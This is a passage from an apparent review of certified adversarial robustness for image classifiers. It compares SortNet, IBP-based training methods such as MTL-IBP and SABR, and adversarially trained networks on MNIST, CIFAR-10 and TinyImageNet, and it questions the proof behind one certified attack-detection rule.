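| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 18.18% (25.69%) | MTL-IBP, 27.73% (35.97%) |

SortNet leads only on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. It trails by more than seven points on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 and by more than nine on TinyImageNet. MTL-IBP's result at 2/255 also exceeds the 62.6% that Blum and colleagues certified by converting Euclidean certificates from randomized smoothing.

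With better tuning, corrected code and the stronger verifier, plain IBP overtook SortNet on three of the five benchmarks. Its certified accuracy rose from 97.95% to 98.26% on MNIST at ε = 0.1, from 93.10% to 93.80% on MNIST at ε = 0.3, and from 17.87% to 19.82% on TinyImageNet. The newer methods' advantage over plain IBP also shrank on some benchmarks. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, tuned plain IBP certified 35.28%, only 0.13 points less than MTL-IBP, but at 2/255 MTL-IBP was still more than eight points ahead.

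Mao and colleagues left out other approaches because they believe IBP-based methods have "universal advantages over non-IBP-based methods". SortNet's result at 8/255 contradicts this, at least if the claim covers Lipschitz networks. SortNet may do relatively well at this radius because the restriction IBP imposes grows with the radius. Between 2/255 and 8/255, MTL-IBP loses 29 points of certified accuracy and SortNet loses 16.

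Comparing a single result per method can still mislead, because each method can trade clean accuracy for certified accuracy. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) therefore compared whole Pareto fronts in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*. A method's Pareto front is the set of settings where neither accuracy can improve without lowering the other. They searched for these settings automatically, varying the learning rate, training radius, IBP loss weight and other choices together.

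For most methods, this search found settings that gave both higher clean accuracy and higher certified accuracy than the published ones. The published results, including some of CTBench's, had often come from poorly tuned settings. SABR was generally the best method when clean accuracy was the priority, and MTL-IBP was generally the best when certified accuracy was.

CTBench's figures are therefore no longer the best for IBP-based training, but SortNet probably still leads at 8/255. IBP-based training would have to gain five points to catch up, and its best published figures rose by only half a point between 2021 and 2024. Kaulen and colleagues also conclude that recent progress has been much smaller than reported, especially at larger radii.

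### Accuracy under attack

Networks trained only to withstand attacks score much higher, but their robustness is not guaranteed. According to Brau and colleagues, the best CIFAR-10 network withstands attacks on 74% of the test images, which is 34 percentage points above SortNet's certified accuracy at 8/255.

Part of this gap comes from data and computing power. The 74% network was trained on 300 million images generated by a diffusion model, which took more than 10²¹ operations. The distance networks were trained on the 50,000 original images, varied only by random cropping and mirroring. CTBench includes adversarially trained networks closer to them in scale. At 8/255, standard PGD training gave 35.93% accuracy under attack, which is lower than SortNet's certified accuracy. A stronger method called EDAC gave 42.48%.

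More data would probably help certified networks too. Brau and colleagues cite Prach and Lampert's finding that doubling the CIFAR-10 training set adds about five points of certified accuracy. At that rate, SortNet's training set would have to double roughly seven times, to about six million images, for it to reach 74%. This estimate is very rough because the rate may differ for ℓ∞ networks, and Brau and colleagues doubt that the gains can continue indefinitely. They also cite a forecast that even empirical robustness will level off at around 90%.

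Adversarially trained networks are also very hard to certify after training. For those in CTBench, the verifier could not prove robustness for any of the first ten test images within the time limit, even on MNIST at ε = 0.1, where the networks withstood attacks on about 99% of the images. Some of these networks may be about as robust as they appear, but nobody can yet prove it with a reasonable amount of computation.

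### SortNet as an attack detector

SortNet also serves as a baseline for methods that detect attacks. In their 2026 paper on certified detection, Zhang and colleagues, a different group from the one behind SortNet, let a classifier refuse suspicious inputs. With SortNet's certificates, the classifier can simply refuse every input whose certified radius is below the attack budget ε. No successful attack can get past this rule. If the attacked image had a certified radius of at least ε, the original image would lie within that radius and have the same predicted class, so the attack would not have changed the prediction.

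On CIFAR-10 with a Euclidean budget of 0.3, the rule caught every attack but rejected 59.0% of the unaltered images. The new method, which rejects an input when its margin is below √2 · Lε for a Lipschitz constant L, also caught every attack but rejected only 31.5% of the unaltered images.

This improvement is hard to explain, because both rules compare the margin with a multiple of ε and refuse the same inputs if the multiple is the same. The factor √2 is correct for networks that are L-Lipschitz in the Euclidean norm. SortNet's ℓ∞ bound with L = 1 guarantees only that the margin changes by at most 2ε, so the factor has to be 2. Unless L already accounts for this, there is no proof that the detector with the lower refusal rate catches every attack.

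### How far do the results support the theory?

GroupSort's 2% certified accuracy on MNIST fits the theory that shallow MaxMin networks are not expressive enough, but the GroupSort and distance networks differed in several ways. The distance network needed 28 times as many operations per image (82.7 million versus 2.9 million). The GroupSort figures also come from plots in a paper by Anil and colleagues, who trained with a loss that stopped falling once margins passed a threshold, and that threshold was too small to certify a radius of 0.3.

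The PGD results suggest a cause besides limited expressive power. The theorem on MaxMin networks limits their margins, and therefore the radius they can certify, but it does not imply that attacks succeed. Yet at ε = 0.3 only 34% of the images withstood the attack, so even the tightest possible certificate could not have covered the other 66%.

MNIST is far from the theorem's worst case. On the OR dataset with 784 inputs, a four-layer MaxMin network can certify a radius of at most about 0.005. On MNIST, GroupSort networks with at most four layers certified 79% of the images at a radius of 0.1, about 20 times as large.

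Among architectures that are expressive enough, changes in training have raised certified accuracy more than changes in architecture. The newer loss raised the distance network's certified accuracy at 8/255 by almost seven points with the same architecture. Switching from that network to SortNet added almost nothing in the median run. At 2/255 the switch added about two points, but SortNet's training method also differed.

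The certified accuracy of IBP-trained networks depends much more on how hard the images are to recognise than on how close the test radius is to the theoretical limit. If the limit that Mirman and colleagues proved mattered in practice, IBP should have the most trouble when the radius is close to half the distance between classes. On MNIST, the radius of 0.3 is 81% of half the distance between the closest training images of different classes, and tuned IBP certifies 93.80% of the test images. On CIFAR-10, the radius of 8/255 is only 30% of that half-distance, and tuned IBP certifies 35.28%.

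The theory does not explain the low clean accuracy either. SortNet is a universal approximator, but when trained for a radius of 8/255, it correctly classifies only 54.84% of unaltered CIFAR-10 test images. The architecture used in CTBench reaches 91.27% with ordinary training.

A robust network does not have to lose this much accuracy. The EDAC network classifies 78.95% of the unaltered images correctly and withstands attacks on 42.48%, about as many as SortNet does. Its true robustness may be lower, since a stronger attack could succeed on more images. MTL-IBP's clean accuracy at this radius is 54.28%, almost the same as SortNet's, even though it trains an ordinary ReLU network with no Lipschitz constraint.
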